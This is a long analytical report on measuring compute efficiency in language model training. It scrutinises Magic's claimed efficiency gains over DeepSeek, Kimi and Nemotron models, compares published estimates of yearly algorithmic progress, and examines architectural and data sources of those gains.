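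Magic also found faults in some of the software it used to run the open models, which could have raised their losses. It therefore asked Fireworks, a company that runs models for customers, to confirm those models' results on Fireworks' own system. Fireworks checked only the open models. Magic had not released its own models when it made the claim, so nobody outside the company could measure their losses. Magic is still the only source for those losses, which are the more important half of the comparison.

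### How the test text changes the multiplier

Magic measured loss on private code, recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions to private mathematics problems. It also split the papers by subject. The multipliers vary widely across these datasets, although the models compared are the same.

| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
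| Private code | 29 | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 24 | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Computer science papers | 62 | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Engineering papers | 26 | 48 | 49 | 38 |
| Physics papers | 16 | 29 | 29 | 24 |
| Mathematics papers | 12 | 21 | 16 | 22 |
| Worked mathematics solutions | 72 | 127 | 58 | 15 |

"Fifty times" fairly describes Magic's results against V4 Pro on code and on research papers as a whole. On worked solutions, Magic could have claimed 127 times by choosing V4 Pro as the baseline, or 15 times by choosing Nemotron. Against V4 Pro alone, the figure falls from 127 on worked solutions to 21 on mathematics papers.

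Part of the variation probably comes from what each company chose to train on. Magic wants its models to write software and automate AI research, and its recipe does best on computer science papers. Magic also fitted curves for test sets in 167 domains, including some it had given low priority, such as local news and sport. Shifting training data towards computer science makes a model better at predicting computer science papers and worse at predicting other text, so the multiplier on those papers rises even if the model learns no more from each token. A competitor that wants a general assistant would gain less from adopting the recipe than the figure of 120 suggests.

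The worked solutions also pose a problem because Kimi K3 wrote them. Magic kept only those with correct answers, but a low loss still means that a model is good at predicting how Kimi K3 writes out mathematics. A base model trained on a lot of machine-written reasoning would have an advantage over one trained mostly on human text. This might explain why Nemotron does so well on these solutions but not on mathematics papers, though Magic does not investigate this.

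Tests of factual knowledge are even harder to keep free of training data, because every developer wants to train on a field's important documents. Magic kept such documents but had another company's language model reword them for the test, to stop models from scoring well by reciting passages. This did not always work. Nemotron predicted specific numbers and phrases in the reworded medical documents so well that Magic suspects it had memorised the originals.

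### Whether the baseline was overtrained

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 48.9 billion active parameters by Magic's count and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 675 tokens per active parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. (DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek V4*, gives more than 32 trillion tokens for both V4 models.) If V4 Pro was overtrained, some of Magic's advantage comes from DeepSeek wanting a model that is cheap to run, not from a worse recipe.

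Hoffmann's formula gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose that α and β are both 0.35, and that a model has r times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter. At the same compute, it has √r times fewer parameters and √r times more tokens than the optimal model. The penalty for limited size grows by a factor of r^(α/2), the penalty for limited data shrinks by the same factor, and the reducible loss rises overall. Since reducible loss falls as C^(−α/2), the model has used this many times more compute than its loss required:

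excess = [(r^(α/2) + r^(−α/2)) / 2]^(2/α)

If the optimum is 20 tokens per parameter, r is 34 for V4 Pro and the excess is a factor of 2.8. Correcting for it would lower Magic's multiplier on private code from 48 to about 17. If the optimum is 5, the ratio that Chen and colleagues found for small Transformers, the excess would be a factor of 6.6 and the multiplier about 7. But the optimum for large mixture-of-experts models may be much higher than 20. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 33 billion active parameters that was trained on 8.5 trillion tokens, about 258 per active parameter. Its developers used scaling laws to guide training on a fixed compute budget. If 258 were also optimal for V4 Pro, the excess would be only 8%.

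The smaller DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, offers some evidence that overtraining is not the main explanation. It was trained on nearly as many tokens as V4 Pro but has only 13.3 billion active parameters, or about 2,400 tokens per active parameter. If overtraining accounted for most of Magic's advantage, the multiplier over Flash should be larger than the multiplier over Pro, but it is at least 40% smaller in every row of the table. The comparison is confounded because Flash also used about a quarter of Pro's compute, and Magic's advantage may grow with scale.

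Readers could judge Magic's claim better if it published its models' parameter and token counts separately, rather than only their product. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model that matched V4 Pro on code would have about 36 billion active parameters and cost roughly three-quarters as much to run as V4 Pro. At V4 Pro's own ratio of 675, it would have about 6 billion and cost an eighth as much. A fiftyfold saving in training compute would be far more impressive in the smaller model, because DeepSeek used training compute to make V4 Pro cheaper to run as well as to lower its loss.

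### A 505-fold gain since 2024

Magic also compares its current recipe, V5, with V2, the one it used in late 2024, and calculates a 505-fold gain in efficiency. By its account, V3, in early 2026, was 1.9 times as efficient as V2; V4, in July, was 11 times as efficient as V3; and V5, in September, was 24 times as efficient as V4. V2 was a low starting point. It was a small model with an architecture designed for very long inputs, and Magic's first attempts to scale up its training "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". On the same chart, DeepSeek V4 Pro is 5.6 times as efficient as V2, Kimi K2 is 10 times as efficient and Nemotron is 24 times as efficient. Much of the 505-fold gain therefore came from catching up with methods that other companies had.

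Dividing 505 by these values gives V5 an advantage of 21 times over Nemotron, 50 times over Kimi K2 and 90 times over V4 Pro. The V4 Pro figure is nearly twice the headline figure for the same pair of recipes, and Magic does not state which test text the chart uses. In its title, Magic claims only "more than ten times", which is easier to defend because the lowest multiplier in the table above is 12.

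Magic credits the gain to tens of separate changes in architecture, optimiser, training objective and data, without naming them. No single breakthrough is necessary, since thirty independent improvements of 23% each would multiply to a gain of about 500 times. To test a proposed change, Magic trains three models across a hundredfold range of compute and keeps the change if a fitted power law suggests that it will help at scale. Three points are very few, because a power law with a floor has three adjustable parameters and can fit any three steadily flattening losses exactly, including their noise. To reduce the risk of error, Magic also tests its combined changes in larger runs, at a tenth of full scale every few weeks and at full scale every few months.

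These large tests are expensive, and the multiplier does not include them. Magic puts the cost of the model that matched V4 Pro at about $0.5 million and that of its largest V5 model at about $4 million. But the V3 run alone used 3.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice as much as the largest V5 model. Together, the runs from V2 to V5 whose compute Magic lists used 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 86% of V4 Pro's training compute. DeepSeek surely ran experiments too, so these runs do not cancel the gain. But a competitor could train a model that matches V4 Pro for $0.5 million only if it already had the recipe.

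Magic also estimates that matching its largest V5 model with V4 Pro's recipe would cost over $100 million. At Magic's own prices, that means at least 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times what DeepSeek used for V4 Pro. DeepSeek has published no V4 model trained at that scale, so Magic is extrapolating DeepSeek's scaling curve well past the recipe's largest known result.

### From matched loss to solved problems

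To see whether low loss leads to useful ability, Magic briefly trained two of its V5 models on mathematics with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the approaches that succeed. It then tested these models, and the finished versions of other companies' models, on 400 private competition problems harder than those of AIME, a well-known American contest. Four of the models have both a loss on the worked solutions and a score on the competition problems.

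| Model | Loss on worked solutions (bits per byte) | Competition problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Magic V5, 1.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.587 | 72% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.619 | 27% |
| Magic V5, 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.647 | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.678 | 65% |

The smaller Magic model had roughly the same loss as V4 Pro on code and research papers and a lower loss on mathematics, yet it solved less than half as many problems. Apart from the larger Magic model, the lower a model's loss, the lower its score. With 400 problems, chance could move each score by four or five percentage points, far too little to explain a gap of 34 points. "Matches DeepSeek V4 Pro" would therefore be badly wrong as a description of the smaller model's mathematical ability in the form that Magic tested.

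The match in loss could still be meaningful despite this, because the two models had very different post-training. V4 Pro went through DeepSeek's full post-training. Magic started reinforcement learning directly from its base models, without first fine-tuning them on example solutions, and limited each attempt to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning. Magic presumes that the other companies used orders of magnitude more compute on this stage. Post-training alone can produce differences this large. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that a new fine-tune of V4 Flash solved 82.7% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 61.8% for the preview version. Magic likewise attributes Nemotron's low score to weak post-training.

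The comparison that favours Magic has the same difficulty. Its larger model beat V4 Pro by seven points, probably after much less reinforcement learning, which suggests a strong base model. But the test covered only mathematics, and Magic had trained its model specifically for mathematics, while DeepSeek also had to prepare V4 Pro for many other uses. The best commercial models scored well above both, with 98% for Anthropic's Claude 5.1 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

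Even the comparison between Magic's own two models, 31% against 72%, may not isolate the effect of pretraining. Magic reports reinforcement learning compute as a percentage of each model's pretraining compute, so at the same percentage the larger model received about ten times as much. A cleaner test would give the smaller Magic model and the base model of DeepSeek's V4 Pro the same reinforcement learning, with the same problems, number of attempts and limit on reasoning. Magic could run this test because the V4 Pro base model is public.

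## How fast the whole field has become more efficient

Magic's figures compare particular recipes. To estimate how fast efficiency improves across all developers, researchers use records of released models, because nobody can afford to retrain a decade of old recipes at full scale. For each model they need a release date, an estimate of training compute and a measure of performance. Their central estimates of the yearly gain run from about threefold to almost sixtyfold. Much of the disagreement comes from which kind of performance they hold equal when comparing models, and how they separate the effect of better recipes from that of larger training runs.

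### Two methods and a conversion

The simpler method fixes a score and tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. If the first model to score 50 on some test used 10²⁵ FLOP and another reached 50 a year later with 10²⁴, the requirement fell tenfold in a year. Researchers plot the logarithm of each record-low compute against the model's release date, fit a straight line, and read the yearly rate from the slope. This requires no theory of how capability depends on compute. But few models set a new low at any one score, so each line has only a handful of points.

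The other method fits one equation to all the models, with performance depending on both compute and release date. It uses far more of the data, but its estimate depends on the form of the equation. Developers also increased compute and improved their recipes during the same years, so it is hard to separate their effects.

Some papers report a halving time, the number of months h in which the compute requirement falls by half. The yearly factor is then

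yearly factor = 2^(12/h)

A halving time of 8 months means efficiency improves by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year, and a halving time of 3 months means a factor of 16. Other papers report a yearly rate g in natural logarithms, which converts to a yearly factor of e^g.

### Pretraining from 2012 to 2023

The familiar estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They gathered results for over 400 models on Penn Treebank and two sets of Wikipedia articles, and had enough information to use about 231 of them. Their main analysis included at most three models from any one paper, since models from the same paper tend to be built in similar ways.

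Their equation starts from Hoffmann's scaling law and treats the passage of time as if it added parameters and data:

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and n and d are the yearly rates at which better recipes increase effective parameters and effective data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months. The preferred version omits the floor E, which could not be determined from the available data.

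The fitted halving time was 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3). The choice of equation adds more uncertainty. When the group pooled the ten best-performing versions of its equation, the median barely moved, to 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 1.6 to 256 times a year. Epoch AI has since used updated data to give an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, with the same central estimate.

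The equation also assumes that a gain has the same multiplier at every scale. Versions in which the exponents changed over time predicted unseen results almost as well, so the data are not enough to tell whether this assumption is true. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold saving, but the group never observed even a 10,000-fold saving in its data. In small-scale experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that the total gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP could be as low as 20-fold. Threefold a year is therefore a reasonable summary of a period when compute was growing quickly, but a poor guide to how much a developer would have saved on a small model of fixed size. The estimate also stops in 2023 and excludes post-training.

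### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Estimates for newer models mostly use benchmarks, which go out of date quickly. Once every good model scores near 100%, a benchmark can no longer separate them, and a harder replacement says nothing about old models that all score near zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The equation is

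score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

The fitting program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through other models that were tested on both benchmarks. Stretching or shifting the whole scale would leave the predictions unchanged, so the group fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which give predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On an imaginary benchmark with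 a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, they would score 6% and 61%. The published index uses the same kind of numbers on a different scale.

The 2025 study fitted its capability scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with fewer than four results. The fit used neither dates nor compute, so the scale does not assume any rate of progress. The capability of the best available model rose by 0.55 units a year (interval 0.45 to 0.67).

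A single number hides differences in what models are good at. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A model's position on the scale therefore depends somewhat on the choice of benchmarks.

### From capability scores to a yearly rate

To turn these scores into an efficiency estimate, Ho and colleagues wrote each model's capability as

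C_m = k × ln F_m + b_m

where F_m is training compute, k is the capability gained from more compute, and b_m is the quality of the recipe. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. With k known, each model's score and compute give its b. Among models at the frontier of capability that were not known to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

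Small changes in k greatly change the estimated gain because k is in an exponent. The Llama 2 family gave a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gave 0.12 and 20 times a year. Including the confidence intervals, the estimates ranged from 1 to 50 times a year. The group had no good explanation for the low k from Llama 3.1 and trusted it less than the other values.

Other reasonable choices also changed the estimate. Tracking the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable models gave 9 times a year. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and date gave 20 times, with an interval of 7 to 40. Directly tracking the least compute needed to reach a fixed capability gave a median of 10 times. Estimating k from all models together gave only 2.7 to 3.5 times, but this approach is biased downwards. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes,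 so the fitted slope for compute includes some of what the recipes contributed.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of performance. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. If g_H is the yearly growth rate of the horizon, g_C that of training compute, and γ the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1% of extra compute, the efficiency rate is

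g_A = g_H/γ − g_C

The estimate of γ comes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, so the small models were overtrained. The analysis corrects for this by replacing each model's compute with what a compute-optimal run would need to reach the same predicted loss. The resulting efficiency gain was 3.5 times a year, with an interval of about 2 to 37. Unlike the 2024 study's figure, this one includes some gains from post-training, but its γ depends on only two model families.

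The estimate also depends on the period measured. A horizon that doubles every 7 months, the trend for 2019 to 2025 that Whitfill and colleagues cite, grows at a logarithmic rate of 1.19 a year. With their γ of 0.454 and compute growing fourfold a year, the formula gives an efficiency gain of 3.4 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, which would raise the gain to about 18 times a year if everything else stayed the same. Faster recent progress may therefore explain some of the gap between the low and high estimates. However, much of that progress came from reasoning models, and the extra compute they use when answering is not counted as training compute.

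### The highest estimates

In a 2025 analysis that Epoch AI includes in its list of estimates, Aaron Scher measured how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score fell, using models released between March 2023 and September 2025. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. He set thresholds every five points from 5 to 65 and, for each one, found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. He fitted a line wherever a threshold had at least two such models. The median slope implied that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average of the logarithmic slopes, with more weight on thresholds he considered informative, gave a factor of 57.

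Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher on the index with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an elevenfold saving, or about 47-fold per year. But the newer model reasons before it answers, and it produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older one. The extra compute needed to run it offsets some of the saving in training compute. Longer answers don't explain all of the saving, though, because the two base models also scored very close to each other on other benchmarks.

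| Estimate | Models and period | What the models must match | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 231 models, 2012–2023 | Loss on Wikipedia and Penn Treebank | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Models with METR results, 2019–2025 | Time horizon | 3.5 | 2–37 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models up to 2025 | Capability across many benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 across Llama families |
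| Scher, 2025 | 80 models, 2023–2025 | Artificial Analysis score | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted) | Mostly 10–100 across choices of data |

### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher's analysis measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the rise in the best capability attainable with a given compute budget as recipes improve. One number would describe both if all recipes improved by a constant multiplier and developers worked independently, but it does not, and distillation is a major reason why.

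DistilBERT needed only 3% of BERT's training compute because it learned from BERT, and that figure excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Learning from a stronger model can likewise reduce the compute needed to reach other existing capabilities, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. Today's best model can still help somewhat by writing or filtering training data for its successor. But imitation is most useful to developers who are behind, and they also benefit from knowing that a capability is possible and sometimes from published details of how others achieved it.

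The effect of distillation is hard to isolate in public data. When the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues included known distilled models, its central estimate fell from 6-fold a year to about 5-fold, although one would expect it to rise. This is only weak evidence that distillation matters little, because developers often don't disclose it and some of the models counted as undistilled may have been distilled too.

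That study's more useful result for frontier progress is the rise in capability at a fixed compute budget, which its main method put at about 0.3 units a year, slightly over half of the total 0.55. A direct comparison of models with similar compute gave a median of 0.4, with results from 0.1 to 1.6. By the main estimate, a developer whose compute stopped growing would still improve its best model at roughly half the recent pace, as long as recipes kept improving as fast as before. They probably wouldn't if the gains depend on scale.

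### Wasteful models and unstable slopes

If the first model in a trend was trained inefficiently, later progress looks faster than it was. xAI's Grok 3, which used a lot of compute, was the first model in Scher's data to reach a score of 45. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute, but the field did not become ten times as efficient in that week. OpenAI's o1 might have set a lower starting point, but it had no usable compute estimate.

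One critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving Scher's results. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the weighted figure fell from 57 to 44 times a year. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought this was a large drop from removing what was effectively one influential model. The median stayed at 16 in the rerun, so it is the safer figure to use.

The instability goes beyond those two models. Scher's slopes range from 2.1 times a year at a score of 50 to about 30,000 at 45. The higher figure is absurd because it converts a fall of about 300-fold over less than seven months into a yearly rate. Only three models set records at a score of 10, and dropping one of them could change the rate to anything from 1.2 to 10 million times a year. Ho and colleagues had the same problem in 2025, with direct estimates from 2 to 400. They noted that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later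 with about a fifth of the compute, which could naively be converted to a gain of 5¹² in a year.

Seven of Scher's twelve slopes lie between 8 and 26 times a year, so the median does not depend on the extremes. But the slopes are not independent, because a model that scores above 40 also counts at 35 and 30, so one efficient release can lower several lines at once. Using only Epoch AI's most confident compute estimates lowered the median to 13, and including every estimate raised it to 70. The data support a catch-up rate well above 3 times a year at these scores, but they are not precise enough to distinguish 10 from 40.

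### Differences between laboratories

The 2024 study uses an equation in which all developers have equally good recipes on any given date. In reality their recipes differ, which can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction. The estimate would be too high if developers with weak recipes supplied most of the early data and those with strong recipes most of the later data, and too low if weak developers joined late. Anson Ho, who co-wrote both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reports in Epoch AI's newsletter that Parker Whitfill raised this objection to one of Ho's papers and calculated that true growth might be up to nine times slower. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". If "nine times slower" refers to the exponential growth rate, a gain of 2.7 times a year would shrink to about 1.1 times.

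The 2025 method is less exposed to this problem because it gives each model its own b, but it still applies a k measured on Meta's models to everyone else's, and its results still depend on which developers are at the frontier. Comparing successive models from one developer avoids most of the problem. A forum post, *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, did this for Alibaba's Qwen models and found gains of about 1 to 10 times a year at fixed compute, with higher values over longer intervals. The whole measured gain is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of comparing different companies, though one developer that was improving quickly may not represent the field.

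### Training for the benchmarks

Developers can also raise scores by training on material that resembles the tests. Older models without that training then look less efficient than they were. The Artificial Analysis index is vulnerable to this because it counts newer kinds of tasks, such as using software tools, that few developers were training for in 2023.

Ho and colleagues looked for the effect in 2025 by splitting benchmarks into those for which a major developer had published a score and those for which none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, to make the two groups similarly difficult, and estimated every model's capability from each group. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers had reported. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference was not statistically significant.

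With k at 0.168, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of two in compute. Even if the gap is real and only the newest models benefit from it, it would inflate a comparison between old and new models by about twofold in total, not twofold every year, so it could not account for most of a gain that has built up over several years. However, the test would not detect training that improves scores on both groups of benchmarks without helping in ordinary use.

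### What to make of the range

In 2026 Ho wrote for Epoch AI that his best guess was that training as a whole, including post-training, becomes 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. One of his own checks gave a lower rate of 2 to 5 times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scored far better on MMLU, and he got the lower rate by comparing that improvement with how much earlier GPT models had improved with extra compute. Ho also found it hard to believe that a rate of 10 had held for long, since it would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years before.

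Others have drawn quite different ranges from the same literature. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a yearly factor of roughly 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain AI, gives 3 to 60. Tadepalli pools four estimates into a central value of 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5, but is mainly interested in how fast the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score is falling. The low range suits pretraining before 2024, but a factor of 10 or more is better supported for the spread of existing capabilities since then. A policymaker concerned with how soon smaller developers can copy a dangerous capability should use the higher figures. Nobody has measured frontier progress well enough to give it a separate yearly factor with much confidence.

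### A forecast that came due in September 2026

Scher and his critic each made a testable prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025, with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. The critic predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least training compute used by any model to reach 65 would be about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10²³, with an interval of 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Compared with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the critic's central forecast is a 13-fold saving and Scher's is a 20-fold saving. A threefold saving would have fallen just outside the critic's interval but inside Scher's.

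Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, and scores on the new versions are much lower. In late September 2026, after the move to version 4.3, the highest score of any model was 58. Because of the new scale, no model reached 65 with any amount of compute. The forecast has therefore failed if read literally, but that isn't evidence about efficiency.

Judging the forecast fairly would require either running the 2025 version of the index on the small models of 2026 or using DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the current version as the new threshold. Both approaches would also require reliable compute estimates for the candidate models. Magic's model of 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP falls within both forecast intervals, but it cannot be checked against the forecast without a score on a comparable version of the index. Magic matched it to a DeepSeek model on pretraining loss and has published only a mathematics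 score for the finished model.

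## Where the efficiency gains come from

A yearly rate of progress for the whole field combines every change that lets a developer match an old result with less compute. Developers have improved architectures and optimisers, chosen better training data, distilled strong models into smaller ones and made fuller use of their chips. Researchers dispute how much each has contributed, and whether architectures improved through a long series of inventions or mainly through one or two large changes.

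### Four sources of efficiency

Moving the normalisation step is one architectural change that saves compute. Early Transformers normalised after each main operation, and later ones normalise before it, which makes training more stable. Gundlach and colleagues measured this change on a small Transformer and found that it cut the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.87, or almost half.

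With better data, a model learns more of what its developer wants per token. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researcher Andrej Karpathy later trained a replica of the largest GPT-2 on FineWeb-Edu. The replica matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, after fewer than 30 billion tokens. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI used about 100 billion. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) interprets this as a three- to fourfold gain and estimates about tenfold for the smallest GPT-2. It attributes only two- to fourfold to the quality of the text, because OpenAI had also trained its models on the same small dataset many times, and models learn less from repeated text.

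Distilled models become more efficient whenever their teachers improve, even if the distillation method stays the same. Steven Byrnes (2026), discussing his post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives a hypothetical case. One developer distils an older Claude model into a 100-billion-parameter model, another distils a newer Claude into a 40-billion-parameter model, and the two small models perform equally well. The second takes 40% as much compute to train as the first if both use the same number of tokens. But the saving comes from whatever made the newer teacher better, which may include a much larger training run that neither developer counts.

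Software can also get more arithmetic out of the same chips. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed the hardware utilisation of well-known training runs: 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022, about 40% for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. Engineers had to work hard to keep utilisation level, because chips in larger clusters lose more time to communication. Suppose a move to a bigger cluster cuts utilisation from 60% to 40%, and new software restores it to 60%. The software would make training on that cluster 1.5 times as fast, even though utilisation would be no higher than before the move.

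### Many small changes to the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model with an older version to see how much worse the model becomes. They trained each version of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer on 20 tokens per parameter, adjusted its learning rate, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

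| Newer component | Older component | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each operation | Normalisation after each operation | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD, an older and simpler optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
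| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Earlier schedules | Below 1.05 |

The group also found that a method's inventors tend to report larger gains than later researchers do. Rotary encoding may be worth more than 1.44 in practice, since it is mainly meant for long inputs and the experiments used sequences of only 128 tokens.

These gains overlap. When the group reverted four components of its Transformer together, efficiency fell only 1.33-fold, although the separate measurements implied a drop of about 3.5-fold. The older components worked well together, so replacing a single modern component with its older version did more damage than restoring the whole older design. A long list of published improvements is therefore poor evidence of a large total gain.

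At this small scale, all the changes tested, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, together improved efficiency less than tenfold. From other papers, the group estimated that the changes it had not tested added less than another tenfold, with mixture-of-experts designs contributing at most about twofold. The combined gain is under 100-fold, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

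### Two changes that matter more at scale

The group then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and has to carry everything it remembers forward in a state of fixed size, while a Transformer can refer back to any earlier token in its context directly. The fitted exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, with a shared floor of 1.9. If C is the Transformer's compute, the multiplier grows in proportion to

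C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. The original measurements were 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, and a revised analysis raised the first to 7.9-fold.

The other scale-dependent change was the switch from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data to Hoffmann's. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from Hoffmann's loss formula without training any models. By their equation, a developer following Kaplan's rule needs 1.2 times as much compute as one following Hoffmann's at 10²⁰ FLOP, and 7.3 times as much at 10²³.

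When the group extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which it took as the frontier in 2025, the total efficiency gain over an LSTM was 21,400-fold. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule contributed a factor of 846, and Hoffmann's correction to that rule contributed a factor of nearly 10. Together, these two changes make up 91% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The remaining changes, including mixture-of-experts, multiplied efficiency by about 2.5.

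### How one change can look like steady invention

Even an unchanging Transformer recipe appears to improve every year when it is compared with the LSTM on ever larger training runs. Byrnes argues that this effect accounts for most of the trend found by Ho and colleagues. If he is right, most of the progress in that trend would have stopped if compute had stopped growing.

One commenter on his post doubts this, because the data included many models of different sizes and dates. The commenter argues that if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, a good statistical analysis should find no progress over time. But compute and date rise together so closely in the data that it is hard to separate their effects. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, now thinks that a large share of the measured gains probably came from scaling up a few such changes. He says this cannot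 be the whole explanation, because capabilities also improved over the previous year, when training compute grew little.

### How far the extrapolation outruns the experiments

In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest Transformer runs used about 10¹⁸. Extending the Transformer's curve to 10²³ FLOP therefore requires extrapolating it by five orders of magnitude. By the published fits, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 10²³, so the multiplier also relies on the LSTM's curve holding for almost ten orders of magnitude beyond the data.

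The group tested the sensitivity of its result by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. For 2023, the revised analysis gives a central total of 3,360-fold, down from 6,930-fold. The range is 485-fold to 35,860-fold if the curves keep their measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold if only the exponents change, though the curves at the extremes of this second range no longer fit the measured losses well. The original total was within about threefold of the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain, but the ranges are so wide that this agreement is weak evidence.

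The LSTM may also have been an unfairly weak baseline. Its recommended settings included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it memorising a small dataset. Turning dropout off lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, that matches the effect of using about eight times the compute, which is more than the Transformer's whole advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP. The group found this setting, but other settings that would improve the LSTM may remain undiscovered, because researchers have spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs.

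The smaller changes may also depend on scale. The exponent was 0.089 for the Transformer with older components and 0.093 for the modern one. The group treats these as nearly identical, but if the difference is real, it would double the modern version's advantage as compute grows from 10¹⁶ to 10²³ FLOP. The growing models that Chen and colleagues tested gained from a similar difference in exponents.

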